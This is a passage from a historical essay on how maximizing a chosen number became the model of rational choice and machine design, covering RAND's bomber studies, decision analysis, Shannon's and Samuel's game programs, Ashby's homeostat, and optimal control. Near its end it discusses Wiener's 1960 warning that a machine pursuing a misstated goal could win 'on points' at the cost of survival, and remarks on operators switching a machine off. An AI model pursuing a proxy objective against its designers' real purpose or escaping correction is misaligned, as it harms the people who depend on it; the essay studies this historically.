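| Damage for a fixed cost | turboprop of about 107,000 pounds |
| Damage per pound of aircraft lost | turboprop of about 107,000 pounds |
| Damage per crew lost | turboprop of about 170,000 pounds |

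Counting lost crews favoured the larger aircraft, presumably because one crew was lost with each aircraft, whatever its size. More calculation could not settle the matter, because someone had to decide how much a crew was worth relative to an aircraft.

The Air Force had already ordered jets and wanted neither turboprop. Staff at its Air University argued that jets would be more efficient if the budget were larger, and that Paxson had given no value to bombers that survived the first strike and could fly again. Truman had proposed to hold defence spending to $14.3 billion for fiscal year 1950, but after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Defense Department had over $47 billion for fiscal year 1951. The Air Force kept its jets, including the B-52, which is still in service.

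In January 1951 six RAND economists, including Hitch, called this difficulty the criterion problem. Choosing the best system, they wrote in *What Is the Best System?*, requires a social utility function that nobody has or knows how to derive. They thought the engineers' ratios would normally pick a wasteful system. Their colleague Roland McKean later gave the example of a bombing system that destroys 10 targets for $1 billion and another that destroys 200 for $50 billion. The cheaper system destroys more targets per dollar, but it "might merely invite and lose a war inexpensively". Subtracting costs from gains is sounder in principle, but Hitch and McKean admitted in 1960 that there was no accepted way to subtract dollars or lost aircraft from destroyed targets. A 1957 RAND method for planning bombing campaigns let its user choose whether to minimize cost or lost crews at a given level of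 destruction.

The theorems of the 1940s and 1950s could not help Paxson, because they derive utilities from preferences that are already consistent. He had no such preferences for the Air Force, so he had to write down the numbers first and hope that they expressed what it wanted. Anyone who builds a machine to maximize something also starts by writing down the numbers.

In 1952 RAND's managers gave up the goal of a rigorous science of war, but the Air Force still adopted the method RAND called "systems analysis". In the 1960s Robert McNamara's Pentagon used it to judge the armed services' proposals. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* noted the irony that his staff had learned the technique at RAND, which the Air Force had created.

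### Decision trees and the price of information

A business could plausibly use profit as its criterion, but it still lacked the probabilities. Howard Raiffa had taught Wald's theory at Columbia, where he adopted subjective probability because of the sure-thing principle. Raiffa (2002) recalls in *Decision Analysis* that he was a "closet subjectivist" there because his fellow statisticians disliked the idea so much. After accepting a post at Harvard in 1957, he met Robert Schlaifer, a classical Greek scholar whom the Business School had asked to teach statistics. Schlaifer had read the standard authors and concluded on his own that they were wrong. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), the two tried to show that subjectivists could do everything other statisticians did, and do it better.

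They and their students also collected probabilities from working experts, many of them design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The experts contradicted themselves, so the interviewers learned to ask each question in two ways and show them the contradictions. The experts were also overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true value half the time did so about a third of the time. These people needed help to work out the consistent probabilities that an agent in Savage's theory has from the outset.

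Many of Raiffa's students knew little mathematics, so he drew problems as decision trees, with branches for choices and for chance events. One of his students wrote a thesis on oil wildcatters, whose drilling decisions make a good example. Suppose drilling costs $1 million, a successful well brings in $5 million, and the chance of oil is 0.25. A seismic test gives a promising result with probability 0.8 if there is oil and 0.4 if there is none.

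Oil and a promising result occur together with probability 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and a dry site and a promising result with probability 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. Half of all tests are therefore promising, and after a promising test the chance of oil is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After an unpromising test it is 0.1. The tree, in millions of dollars and before paying for the test, is:

```
No test
  drill:        0.25 × 5 − 1 =  0.25   <- best
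  don't drill:                  0
Test
  promising (probability 0.5)
    drill:      0.4 × 5 − 1  =  1.0    <- best
    don't drill:                0
  unpromising (probability 0.5)
    drill:      0.1 × 5 − 1  = −0.5
    don't drill:                0      <- best
```

We solve the tree from the tips back to the root, as in Bellman's method. With the test, the wildcatter expects to make 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0 = $0.5 million. Without it, he expects $0.25 million, so he should pay at most $250,000 for the test. If a clairvoyant could tell him for certain whether there was oil, he would drill only on good sites and expect 0.25 × 4 = $1 million, so her advice would be worth $750,000. If a successful well brought in $12 million, however, the test would be worth nothing, because he would drill even after an unpromising result (0.1 × 12 − 1 = $0.2 million).

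The clairvoyant comes from "Information Value Theory" (1966) by Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who had earlier written a book on Markov decision processes. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, date the name "decision analysis" to 1963, and Raiffa adopted it independently for a course in 1964. In a summary of the method, Howard singled out its ability to put an economic value on removing some or all of the uncertainty. This gives an agent that maximizes expected utility a reason to gather information before it acts and a way to calculate how much that information is worth.

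The criterion problem persisted. Raiffa spent the summer of 1964 criticizing RAND's reports and often found that analysts had neglected competing objectives and so optimized the wrong function. "All too often", he recalled, "the hard drove out the soft." He and his student Ralph Keeney developed ways to build one utility function from several objectives by asking the decision maker about trade-offs. In effect, this returned to von Neumann and Morgenstern's procedure of starting from preferences, and it required a person who could answer the questions. Howard and Matheson complained that people confused decision analysis with decision trees, which was like confusing surgery with the scalpel. They held that most of the work lay in finding the right problem and interpreting the results.

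### Simon's satisficer

Herbert Simon, who taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and consulted for RAND, doubted that people could do this much calculation for most of their decisions. In "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955) he argued that a theory of rationality has to fit the information and computing power that the chooser actually has. Someone selling a house doesn't know every offer she might receive or its probability. She sets a price that would content her and takes the first offer that reaches it, and if none comes she lowers the price. Simon called accepting the first option that is good enough satisficing. Like a thermostat, a satisficer stops when it reaches a set level. Treating the seller as a maximizer who counts the cost of waiting doesn't remove the difficulty, because finding the best moment to stop waiting is another maximization problem, often harder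 than the original one. Simon's objection is compatible with maximization as an ideal for an agent with unlimited time and memory, but it weakens the case for maximization as a description of people or a design for a real machine.

### What the analysts believed

Historians disagree about how far the people at RAND trusted their own methods. In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), Paul Erickson and five co-authors describe a Cold War ideal in which rationality meant following formal rules that should give the same answer whoever applies them and leave little to judgement. S. M. Amadae's *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy* (2003) traces rational choice theory to RAND and argues that the theory gave American democracy and markets an intellectual defence against communism. William Thomas, in *Rational Action* (2015), describes the analysts as practical people who built models to help officials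 think and knew what the models left out.

Weaver's theory of military worth and Paxson's 400,000 combinations fit the account in Erickson's book well. But the economists who named the criterion problem in 1951 wrote that "there can be no escape from the need for judgment" in choosing objectives. RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* warned that asking fruitful questions matters more than manipulating the model. Bellman said in his autobiography that mathematics could not handle society's problems partly because "we don't even know how to make our objectives reasonably precise", though he was writing decades later, so this is weaker evidence of what he thought in 1950. On the whole, Thomas seems right about the analysts after Paxson's failure. Their caution was easy to lose, however, because Bellman's equation works equally well with a badly chosen criterion, and students can learn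 it without learning about Paxson's bomber study.

Recht's book, *The Irrational Decision*, treats the same history as a warning. Bultheel's (2026) review of the same title reports his claim that digital computers entrenched this kind of rationalism by making it possible on a large scale. Recht would use optimization only for problems with an unambiguous, measurable and stable objective, and leave the others to values and experience. Cho, in *The Irrational Decision by Recht [2026]*, a machine-learning researcher who reviewed the book favourably, adds that people in his field often invent a faulty proxy and declare it the perfect objective.

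Kun agrees with much of this but thinks that computing is "a sideshow" in the book. Recht's examples of failure include rigid rules for clinical trials and policies based on behavioural economics, and Kun points out that people could have made all those mistakes with pencil and paper. He has a good case about the policies, but computers mattered more to the spread of optimization itself. Bellman recalled that inventing algorithms was not very interesting until there were machines to run them. Recht's condition about objectives doesn't depend on computers, though, since Paxson would have had to decide what a crew was worth even if he had done every sum by hand.

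## Chess and checkers programs and the evaluation function, 1949–1967

The rules of chess supply the criterion that Paxson had to invent for his bombers, which is largely why the first machines that visibly chose by maximizing a number played board games. Even Wiener, the leading advocate of feedback, sketched a chess machine of this kind in a note at the end of *Cybernetics*. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) gave the full design. Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had presented it in New York in March 1949. He granted that a chess machine might have no practical importance, but he hoped it would lead to machines that designed circuits, translated languages or made strategic decisions in simplified military operations. He started with chess partly because its allowed moves and its goal are sharply defined.

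### Why the program needs an evaluation function

Chess involves no chance after the draw for colours, and both players see the whole board. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory therefore implies that every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. Suppose a machine could calculate a function f(P) that equals +1 if position P is won for the machine, 0 if it is drawn and −1 if it is lost. It could then play perfectly by choosing the legal move that leads to the position with the highest f.

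In some games, it is easy to work out who will win from a given position if both sides play perfectly. In Nim, two players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. If the pile sizes are written in binary and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose to a perfect opponent. Piles of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in each column, so the player about to move loses. Westinghouse exhibited a machine that played Nim perfectly at the New York World's Fair.

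Nobody knows such a formula for chess. In principle a machine could follow every line of play to the end and work backward, but a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10¹²⁰. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10¹⁰⁶ years for its first move. (Shannon wrote "over 10⁹⁰ years", which is true but modest.) The program has to stop looking long before the end and score the positions where it stops. The scoring formula is its evaluation function, and Shannon offered one as an illustration. If Δ stands for White's number minus Black's, it is:

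f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

In the formula, K, Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns each side has. D, S and I are the numbers of its doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weak, and M is the number of its legal moves. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop, but White also has one more isolated pawn and only 25 legal moves to Black's 30. With all else equal, the score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +1, so White is ahead by about a pawn.

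The piece values were common knowledge among chess players, and Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 his own rough estimates. The formula can take many values, while the true f has only three. He thought this suited players who make mistakes, because a player who is a queen ahead can win more easily than one who is a pawn ahead. The difference would not matter to perfect players. He imagined that two of them would look over the pieces and, before making a move, either agree to a draw or have one player resign.

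### Choosing a move by minimax

White can't count on reaching the position with the highest score, because Black also gets to move. Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program scores the nine resulting positions.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | +6, +1, +3 | +1 |
| B | +9, −7, +4 | −7 |
| C | −2, −6, +5 | −6 |

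The lowest score for each move comes from an example of Shannon's, and the others are made up. Move B could lead to +9, but Black would choose the reply that leads to −7. White should therefore choose A, whose lowest score is the highest of the three. This is the minimax procedure. To look further ahead, the program starts from the last positions it can reach and works back, taking the lowest score wherever Black moves and the highest wherever White moves.

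The program can reach the same choice without scoring all nine positions. Once it has calculated that A guarantees +1, it can drop B as soon as it finds the reply worth −7, and it can drop C after the first reply, worth −2. This shortcut, now called alpha-beta pruning, avoids scoring three of the nine positions here and far more in deep searches.

A fixed stopping point causes a different problem. If the program stops halfway through an exchange of queens, the formula will show White a queen ahead when Black is about to take White's queen in return. Shannon therefore wanted programs to score only quiet positions. He also wanted them to examine only promising moves, because looking three moves ahead for each side would otherwise require scoring about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at a microsecond each. He contrasted this with an experiment by the Dutch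 psychologist Adriaan de Groot, in which a chess master thinking aloud considered 44 positions.

### Numbers that can be averaged

Shannon's program chooses the move with the highest number, but it is not an expected-utility maximizer, because minimax uses the numbers only to rank positions. Shannon remarked that the king's value of 200 was artificial and that any number larger than all the other terms combined would do, so the program would choose the same moves if the value were 2,000.

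If chess involved dice, the exact value assigned to the king would matter. Suppose White could either win a pawn for certain or take a gamble that wins a queen with probability 0.99 and loses the king with probability 0.01. If a pawn is worth 1, a queen 9 and the king 200, the gamble is worth 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 200 = 6.91, which is more than the pawn, so White should take it. If the king is worth 2,000, the gamble is worth −11.09, and White should take the pawn instead.

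Russell and Song, in *Rational Decisions*, a set of lecture slides for Berkeley's introductory course on AI, make the same point with a smaller example. One action leads to 0 or 40 and another to 20 or 30. Squaring the four numbers keeps their order. If the two results of each action are equally likely, we get:

| | First action | Second action | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result | 0 | 20 | second |
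| Average result | 20 | 25 | second |
| Worst result, squared numbers | 0 | 400 | second |
| Average result, squared numbers | 800 | 650 | first |

Squaring the scores reverses the choice by average but leaves the choice by worst result unchanged. A backgammon program therefore needs scores whose relative differences are meaningful, which is what von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles were designed to measure. A chess program that searches by minimax needs neither probabilities nor the independence axiom. It draws on von Neumann's theory of games but little on his theory of utility, although both appeared in the same book. Minimax is also a poor rule for dice games, because a backgammon player who always assumed the worst roll would almost never leave a piece exposed.

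### Samuel's checkers program

Shannon thought his machine's chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes. He suggested that a second program might adjust the coefficients based on the results of games, but he thought the known methods were impractical. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had already begun working on the problem in his spare time. His first checkers program ran in 1952, and in February 1956 he demonstrated a learning program on television. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn to beat the person who had programmed it after eight or ten hours of play.

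Samuel's program chose moves by minimax, usually in about 30 seconds. Its evaluation function was a weighted sum like Shannon's, with terms such as mobility and control of the centre. The program used 16 terms at a time from a list of 38 that Samuel supplied. It had to learn the weight of each term, including whether the term should count for or against a position.

Samuel's checkers program adjusted the weights in its scoring formula by comparing two scores. After each of its moves, the program stored the score the formula gave the board. At its next turn, it looked several moves ahead and carried the resulting score back to the current position. Samuel called the new score minus the stored one delta. If the stored score was +4 and the new one was +7, delta was +3, which suggested that the formula had undervalued the earlier position. Terms that had raised the earlier score should then have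 counted for more, and terms that had lowered it for less. If delta was negative, the correction went the other way. The program set the weights from a running record of how often each term's sign agreed with the sign of delta, rather than changing them immediately. If a term did badly too often, the program replaced it with one from a reserve list.

Samuel wanted the score of the present board to resemble the score at the end of the most likely line of play, because a score calculated closer to the end of the game is usually more accurate. If the two scores always matched, scoring the present board would be as good as looking ahead to the end of the game.

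So the program chose its moves like a maximizer but learned more like a regulator. The learning procedure measured an error, adjusted the formula to reduce it, and made no change when delta was below a set minimum. Samuel also ran into oscillation, the usual failure of regulators. An early version compared scores from before and after a change in the formula, and he likened the resulting oscillations to those caused by long delays in a feedback loop.

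A learner that only shrinks an error can also succeed in a useless way. If the formula did nothing but count the squares on the board, its score would never change, and delta would always be zero. Samuel noticed this and prevented it by including a term for the difference in pieces, which the program could not alter. He called its sign "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". If someone reversed the sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and would learn to do that better and better. (Wiener soon drew a broader warning from Samuel's program.)

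Even with the right sign, a program that scored its position as winning did not necessarily finish the game. With two kings against one, nearly every move keeps a winning position, so the scores gave the program no basis for choosing the direct route. Samuel therefore reduced a score slightly each time the program carried it back a move, so that quick wins scored higher than slow ones and slow losses higher than quick ones. He reported that several early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked this "direction sense".

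Samuel tested the program by having one version, the learner, adjust its formula while playing a copy whose formula stayed fixed during each game. The learner won 16 of the first 28 games and lost 12, and its play improved from extremely poor to better than average. But the learning was erratic, and at least 20 different terms had the largest weight at some point. In a second series, after several changes to the procedure, the learner won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel cautioned that the two series were not strictly comparable, because the copy took over the learner's improved formula less often in the second, partly because of a programming error.

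In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel replaced the weighted sum with tables that scored combinations of features, and used alpha-beta pruning to look much further ahead. The program improved greatly but still could not outplay checkers masters.

### Taking the first acceptable move

Allen Newell and Clifford Shaw of RAND designed a chess program with Herbert Simon, and the three described it in 1958 in "Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity". The program had separate goals, such as keeping the balance of material, controlling the centre and developing the pieces, and it generated moves for each goal. It looked ahead from each move and recorded a separate value for each goal. It then compared moves on the most important goal first, instead of adding the values together. Following Simon's idea of satisficing, it played the first move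 it found that reached a set level of acceptability and did not look for a better one.

The program was slow and played weakly, and the strongest chess programs of the next few decades relied on fast search and a single score for each position. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions per second. This is good evidence that maximizing a score is the better way to build a chess program when computing power is plentiful. It is weaker evidence against Simon's view of rationality, because none of these programs worked out the best move in the full game. They searched until their time ran out, then chose the move with the highest score, which was a substitute for winning.

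### Backgammon, AlphaZero and the expected result

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM applied expected values to backgammon, a game with dice. He trained a neural network called TD-Gammon by having it play against itself. Like Samuel's program, it corrected its estimate for one position using its estimate for a later one, by a method from reinforcement learning. Unlike Samuel's scores, its estimates were probabilities of winning and losing, including the double wins called gammons, and the program used them to calculate the expected payoff of each move. It played nearly as well as the best human players.

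In 2017 DeepMind applied a similar idea to chess, which has no dice. Its program AlphaZero played against itself to learn to estimate the expected result of a position, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. When looking ahead, it averages these estimates, whereas Shannon's machine would take the highest and lowest scores. With perfect play the result of any chess position is settled, so the average reflects only the program's uncertainty about how the game will go. In this respect AlphaZero resembles Savage's agent more than Shannon's machine does.

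The sizes of the numbers +1, 0 and −1 now matter, not just their order as in minimax. A value of 0.2 can mean a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of losing, or a 20 per cent chance of winning and an 80 per cent chance of drawing. AlphaZero treats these two positions as equally good. A player who needs only a draw to win a tournament would much prefer the second, but the program's goal doesn't include tournament results.

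### A goal confined to the board

Shannon observed that his machine would readily sacrifice a queen for checkmate if the checkmate came within the range of its search. The sacrifice would be right, because nothing in chess matters except winning, and a queen is only a means to that. Paxson could not treat a bomber crew this way. The goal is also confined to the board. No legal move gives a player a faster computer or keeps anyone from switching the machine off, so the designers had no reason to ask whether a stronger player would try to do either. Checkmate also ends the game, so the true goal of chess, like the thermostat's squared error, has a best possible value that a player can reach.

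Games also make a bad formula easier to detect. Russell and Song warn their students of the "optimizer's curse": if someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate is probably too high. Suppose a chess player has 30 equally good moves, and the score of each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a pawn. The highest score will be about one pawn too high on average. A chess programmer discovers such errors when the program loses and can correct the formula before the next game, whereas the Air Force could have tested Paxson's formula only in a war. Samuel chose a game because it removes many of the complications of real life. One of his requirements was definite, known rules, which he noted that many economically important problems lack.

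## How cybernetics lost its place and control theory turned to optimization, 1948–1975

While Shannon and Samuel were writing evaluation functions, W. Ross Ashby, the research director of a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester, was trying to explain the brain as a regulator. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he asked why learning usually changes an animal's behaviour for the better. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may sniff at it, stalk it or walk into it. An experienced cat sits where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, and moves when the fire burns up or dies down. A thermostat doesn't explain how the kitten learns to do this, because someone has to connect a thermostat correctly before it works.

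### The homeostat

Ashby started from "essential variables", the quantities an animal must keep within limits to stay alive. Blood glucose, for example, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. He defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps these variables within their limits, and he applied the definition widely, including to cars, whose springs limit the stress on passengers' bones.

In 1948 he built a machine to show how a system could find such behaviour by itself. The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the others a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the centre, and these currents pushed the other magnets. The settings of the circuits determined whether the pushes brought the magnets back or drove them further out. A switch in each unit could step through 25 settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers,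 so the four switches together offered 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. The machine worked like this:

1. Someone pushes a magnet. If the present settings make the system stable, all four magnets return to the centre and the switches stay where they are.
2. If the settings make it unstable, the magnets swing further and further out.
3. When a magnet passes about 45 degrees, a relay closes and that unit's switch steps to its next random setting.
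4. The switches go on stepping until some combination brings the magnets back.

Ashby called this property ultrastability. In one demonstration he reversed a connection in a single unit, and the first new setting happened to restore stability. He reversed it again, and the unit went through three bad settings before it reached a good one. He compared the machine with an autopilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round. An ordinary autopilot would roll the plane further over "to the very end". A homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but would try other settings once the roll passed its limit.

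The homeostat makes no forecasts and does not compare its options. It keeps the first setting that works, much as Simon's house seller takes the first acceptable offer. Some of Ashby's fellow cyberneticians were unimpressed. At the Macy conference of 1952 Julian Bigelow remarked that it might be a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knew what. Grey Walter, who built robot tortoises in Bristol, compared it to a cat by the fire that stirs only when disturbed and then goes back to sleep. (Harry Klopf's rejection of this picture of animals, in 1972, later helped to start reinforcement learning.)

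A worse problem was the time the homeostat needed. Suppose each variable has an even chance of being stable under a random setting, and the machine must get them all right at once. With four variables it needs 16 tries on average. With a hundred it needs about 10³⁰, which at one try per second would take some 10²² years. Ashby knew that ultrastability alone was inadequate in systems where everything affects everything else. His remedy was to have many variables that stay constant for long periods, so that parts of the system can settle separately. If each of the hundred variables could settle alone and keep its setting, each would need only two tries on average. But Pickering (2010) recounts in *Sketches of Another Future*, a talk on the history of British cybernetics, that the larger machine Ashby built on these lines in the 1950s foundered. Battle, in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, simulated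 the original design and found that it took longer as units were added. Samuel's checkers program had a large advantage here because the sign of its error showed whether each weight should go up or down, whereas crossing a limit in the homeostat showed only that something was wrong.

### Regulators as solutions to optimization problems

Engineers kept building regulators but changed how they designed them. A designer had usually adjusted a feedback loop until it responded quickly without swinging too much. Wiener's wartime work on prediction, which he published openly in 1949, replaced some of this adjustment with calculation. Suppose a signal varies around zero with a mean square of 4, and the instrument adds unrelated noise with a mean square of 1. If we estimate the signal by multiplying each reading by a, the mean squared error is 4(1 − a)² + a², which is lowest at a = 0.8. An engineer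 who accepts squared error as the criterion can therefore calculate a instead of adjusting it by trial and error.

In the Soviet Union, Lev Pontryagin and his students worked in the mid-1950s on steering a system to a target at the least cost, for example in the shortest time. Their maximum principle uses the function

H(x, u, p) = p · f(x, u) − L(x, u)

Here x is the state of the system, u the control, f(x, u) the rate at which the state changes, and L the cost per unit of time. The numbers p give the value, over the rest of the path, of a small change in the state now. On an optimal path, the control at every moment is the one that maximizes H. Suppose a cart must travel 100 metres as quickly as possible, starting and ending at rest, and can speed up or slow down by at most 1 metre per second each second. The principle then gives full acceleration for ten seconds and full braking for ten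 more.

Rudolf Kalman, who worked at a research institute in Baltimore, connected optimization to ordinary feedback in 1960. His linear-quadratic regulator applies when the state changes in proportion to the present state and the control, and the cost is a sum of squares. Let x_t be the number of degrees by which a room is above its setpoint at hour t, and u_t the number of degrees that an air conditioner adds during the next hour, negative if it cools. If nothing else affects the room, x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t. The designer wants small gaps and little effort, and so minimizes

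J = Σ (q · x_t² + r · u_t²)

The weights q and r express how much each matters. Take q = 1 and r = 2. Since all the costs are squares, we can guess that the lowest possible total cost from a gap x is p · x² for some number p. Bellman's equation then becomes

p · x² = min over u of [x² + 2u² + p · (x + u)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −p · x / (2 + p). Putting this back into the equation gives p² − p − 2 = 0, whose only positive solution is p = 2. The optimal rule is therefore

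u_t = −½ · x_t

The air conditioner should close half the remaining gap each hour. If the room starts 4 degrees too cold, it warms by 2 degrees, then 1, then ½, and so on, at a total cost of 32. Closing the whole gap at once would cost 48, and closing a quarter of it each hour would cost about 41.

This is an ordinary feedback law. The designer does the optimization once, on paper, and the device only multiplies a reading by one half. Herbert Simon had shown in 1956 that when costs are quadratic, random disturbances that average zero do not change the best rule. The air conditioner is therefore a simple regulator that also maximizes expected utility, where utility is minus the cost.

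The equivalence does not hold for every working controller, however. One that corrected one and a half times the gap would take the room from 4 degrees too cold to 2 too warm to 1 too cold, and so on toward the setpoint. But no positive weights q and r make that rule optimal, because the best fraction to correct is always below one. In 1964 Kalman worked out which feedback laws are optimal for some quadratic cost, and many working regulators fall outside that class.

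The new theory suited digital computers and systems with many variables, and NASA used Kalman's related method for estimating a system's state from noisy readings to navigate the Apollo spacecraft. Factories mostly kept their older, hand-tuned controllers. Optimal controllers also depended on the accuracy of the designer's model. In 1978 John Doyle showed that an optimal controller that estimates the state from noisy readings can become unstable if the model is even slightly wrong. Even so, by the 1970s students of control theory learned to begin by writing down a cost function. AI researchers who later drew on control theory were therefore adopting a theory of optimization, in which the regulator was a special case.

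### Dartmouth

The founders of AI had other reasons for abandoning the regulator. In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, began organizing a summer meeting on thinking machines. He and Shannon were editing a volume of papers for which Shannon had insisted on the modest title *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian and wanted a bolder name for the meeting, so he chose "artificial intelligence". He wrote decades later that he had also wanted to avoid association with cybernetics. He thought its focus on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

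The break with cybernetics was incomplete. The volume McCarthy edited included a paper by Ashby, and a participant's list of those who came to Dartmouth in 1956 includes Ashby, McCulloch and Bigelow, though not Wiener. *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Kline 2011) draws on unpublished archives and describes the relations among the three fields as complex. McCarthy's late recollection is better evidence of his own motives than of other people's.

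The subject did change, though. Mitchell's *Symbols versus Cybernetics* quotes the organizers' aims: to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. Proving a theorem, for example, is hard to describe in cybernetic terms as holding an essential variable within limits. Newell and Simon already had a program that proved theorems in logic by manipulating symbols. They regarded minds and computers as two species of one genus, and their approach soon dominated the field. Their program did not maximize expected utility either, since it looked for a proof and stopped when it found one. Symbolic AI displaced cybernetics well before most AI researchers took up expected utility.

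Differences in funding widened the gap. From 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for large computing groups at a few universities, and those at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie became the centres of symbolic AI. Wiener had publicly refused military work since 1947. Other cyberneticians accepted it, including Ashby, who had Air Force support at the University of Illinois after moving there in 1961. But the Illinois laboratory was small, and it closed in the mid-1970s after Congress restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. AI faced the same restriction, but by then it had bigger laboratories and many more students.

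In Britain the cyberneticians had even less of an institutional base. Pickering's history *The Cybernetic Brain*, as quoted in the review *Cybernetics in Action*, describes their field as "antidisciplinary and interinstitutional". Pickering means this mostly as praise, but people who work outside university departments seldom train successors. He values the British work as a science of getting along with systems too complex for anyone to understand fully. His *Brains, selves and spirituality in the history of cybernetics* (2008) contrasts AI's view of the brain, which deliberates using representations, with the cybernetic view, in which the brain is an organ of action like any other. Some of the projects he admires were very odd. Stafford Beer, a management consultant, hoped to replace a factory's managers with a pond whose organisms would adapt to changes in the business, but the plan failed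 because it was hard to get ponds to respond to human concerns.

Pickering says he has "gone native" and is not trying to explain the course cybernetics took. He has also admitted that he made up his own story of what the British cyberneticians had in common. He shows why a regulator might be an attractive model of a mind in an unpredictable world. But the homeostat could not do what the Dartmouth group wanted, and its successor did not work, so his examples give little reason to think that symbolic AI won only because it had more money.

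### Must a good regulator be a model?

Marvin Minsky's part of the Dartmouth proposal called for a machine that would build an abstract model of its surroundings and try out solutions inside it before acting. Ashby's homeostat has no such model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Ashby and Roger Conant, an engineer at Illinois, argued that any sufficiently good regulator needs one. By then Ashby thought little of regulation by error, which responds only after the regulated quantity has changed, and he and Conant called it "primitive and demonstrably inferior". A cow's brain regulates by error when it raises heat production because the blood has cooled. In cold air, nerves in the cow's skin trigger the same response before the blood cools.

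In Conant and Ashby's theorem, the state of the system and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. The best regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how widely they are spread and is zero if the same outcome always occurs. Suppose that in cold weather a regulator sometimes sets the heater to medium, which gives 20 degrees, and sometimes to high, which gives 23. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever temperature is already more common. An optimal regulator therefore never produces different outcomes in the same state. If two actions give the same outcome, it can drop one without raising the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then has exactly one action for each state, and they call this mapping from states to actions a model.

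Conant and Ashby concluded that making a model was now compulsory rather than optional, and that their theorem founded a "theoretical neurology". The theorem proves much less. By their own account, a regulator can be optimal without being a model if it is unnecessarily complex. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct, and that a device that merely copies its input would count as a model. A device that always does the same thing would also count if one action were best in every state. Conant and Ashby also measure success by low entropy in the outcome, which is strange because a heater stuck on that keeps a room at exactly 40 degrees would score perfectly.

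Wentworth shows that a regulator needs a real internal model if it must choose optimally, receive information before its task is selected from many possible ones, and store as little of that information as it can. What it stores is then equivalent to the probabilities it should assign to the states of the system, which makes it close to Savage's agent. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the weaker idea of regulation and prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. Neither result implies that a simple regulator such as a thermostat plans. In the 2025 result, the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, as they presumably are for many simple robots that do their jobs without any apparent model.

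### Wiener's warning

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an essay in *Science*, took its main example from Samuel's checkers program rather than from a feedback machine. Wiener imagined that a government might train a similar machine to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. The machine could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if their rules for victory differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win "on points" at the cost of national survival.

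He gave a more everyday example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner might go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A factory that held its stock at a setpoint of 10,000 bottles would have stopped by itself. Both of Wiener's dangerous machines maximize a score that has no target level, though he did not draw this comparison himself. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

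Wiener, however, did not see his machines as the maximizers of economic theory. He denied that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory described real game-playing programs, which relied on incomplete evaluations and the record of past games. He traced the danger to a failure of feedback between the machine and the people in charge of it. A patient with ataxia can have healthy muscles but be unable to stand, because the nerves do not carry signals about where the limbs are. Similarly, the operators of a very fast machine may be able to switch it off but find out too late that they should. Wiener did not argue that the machine would try to stop them from switching it off.

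## I. J. Good's decision theory and the ultraintelligent machine, 1950–1982

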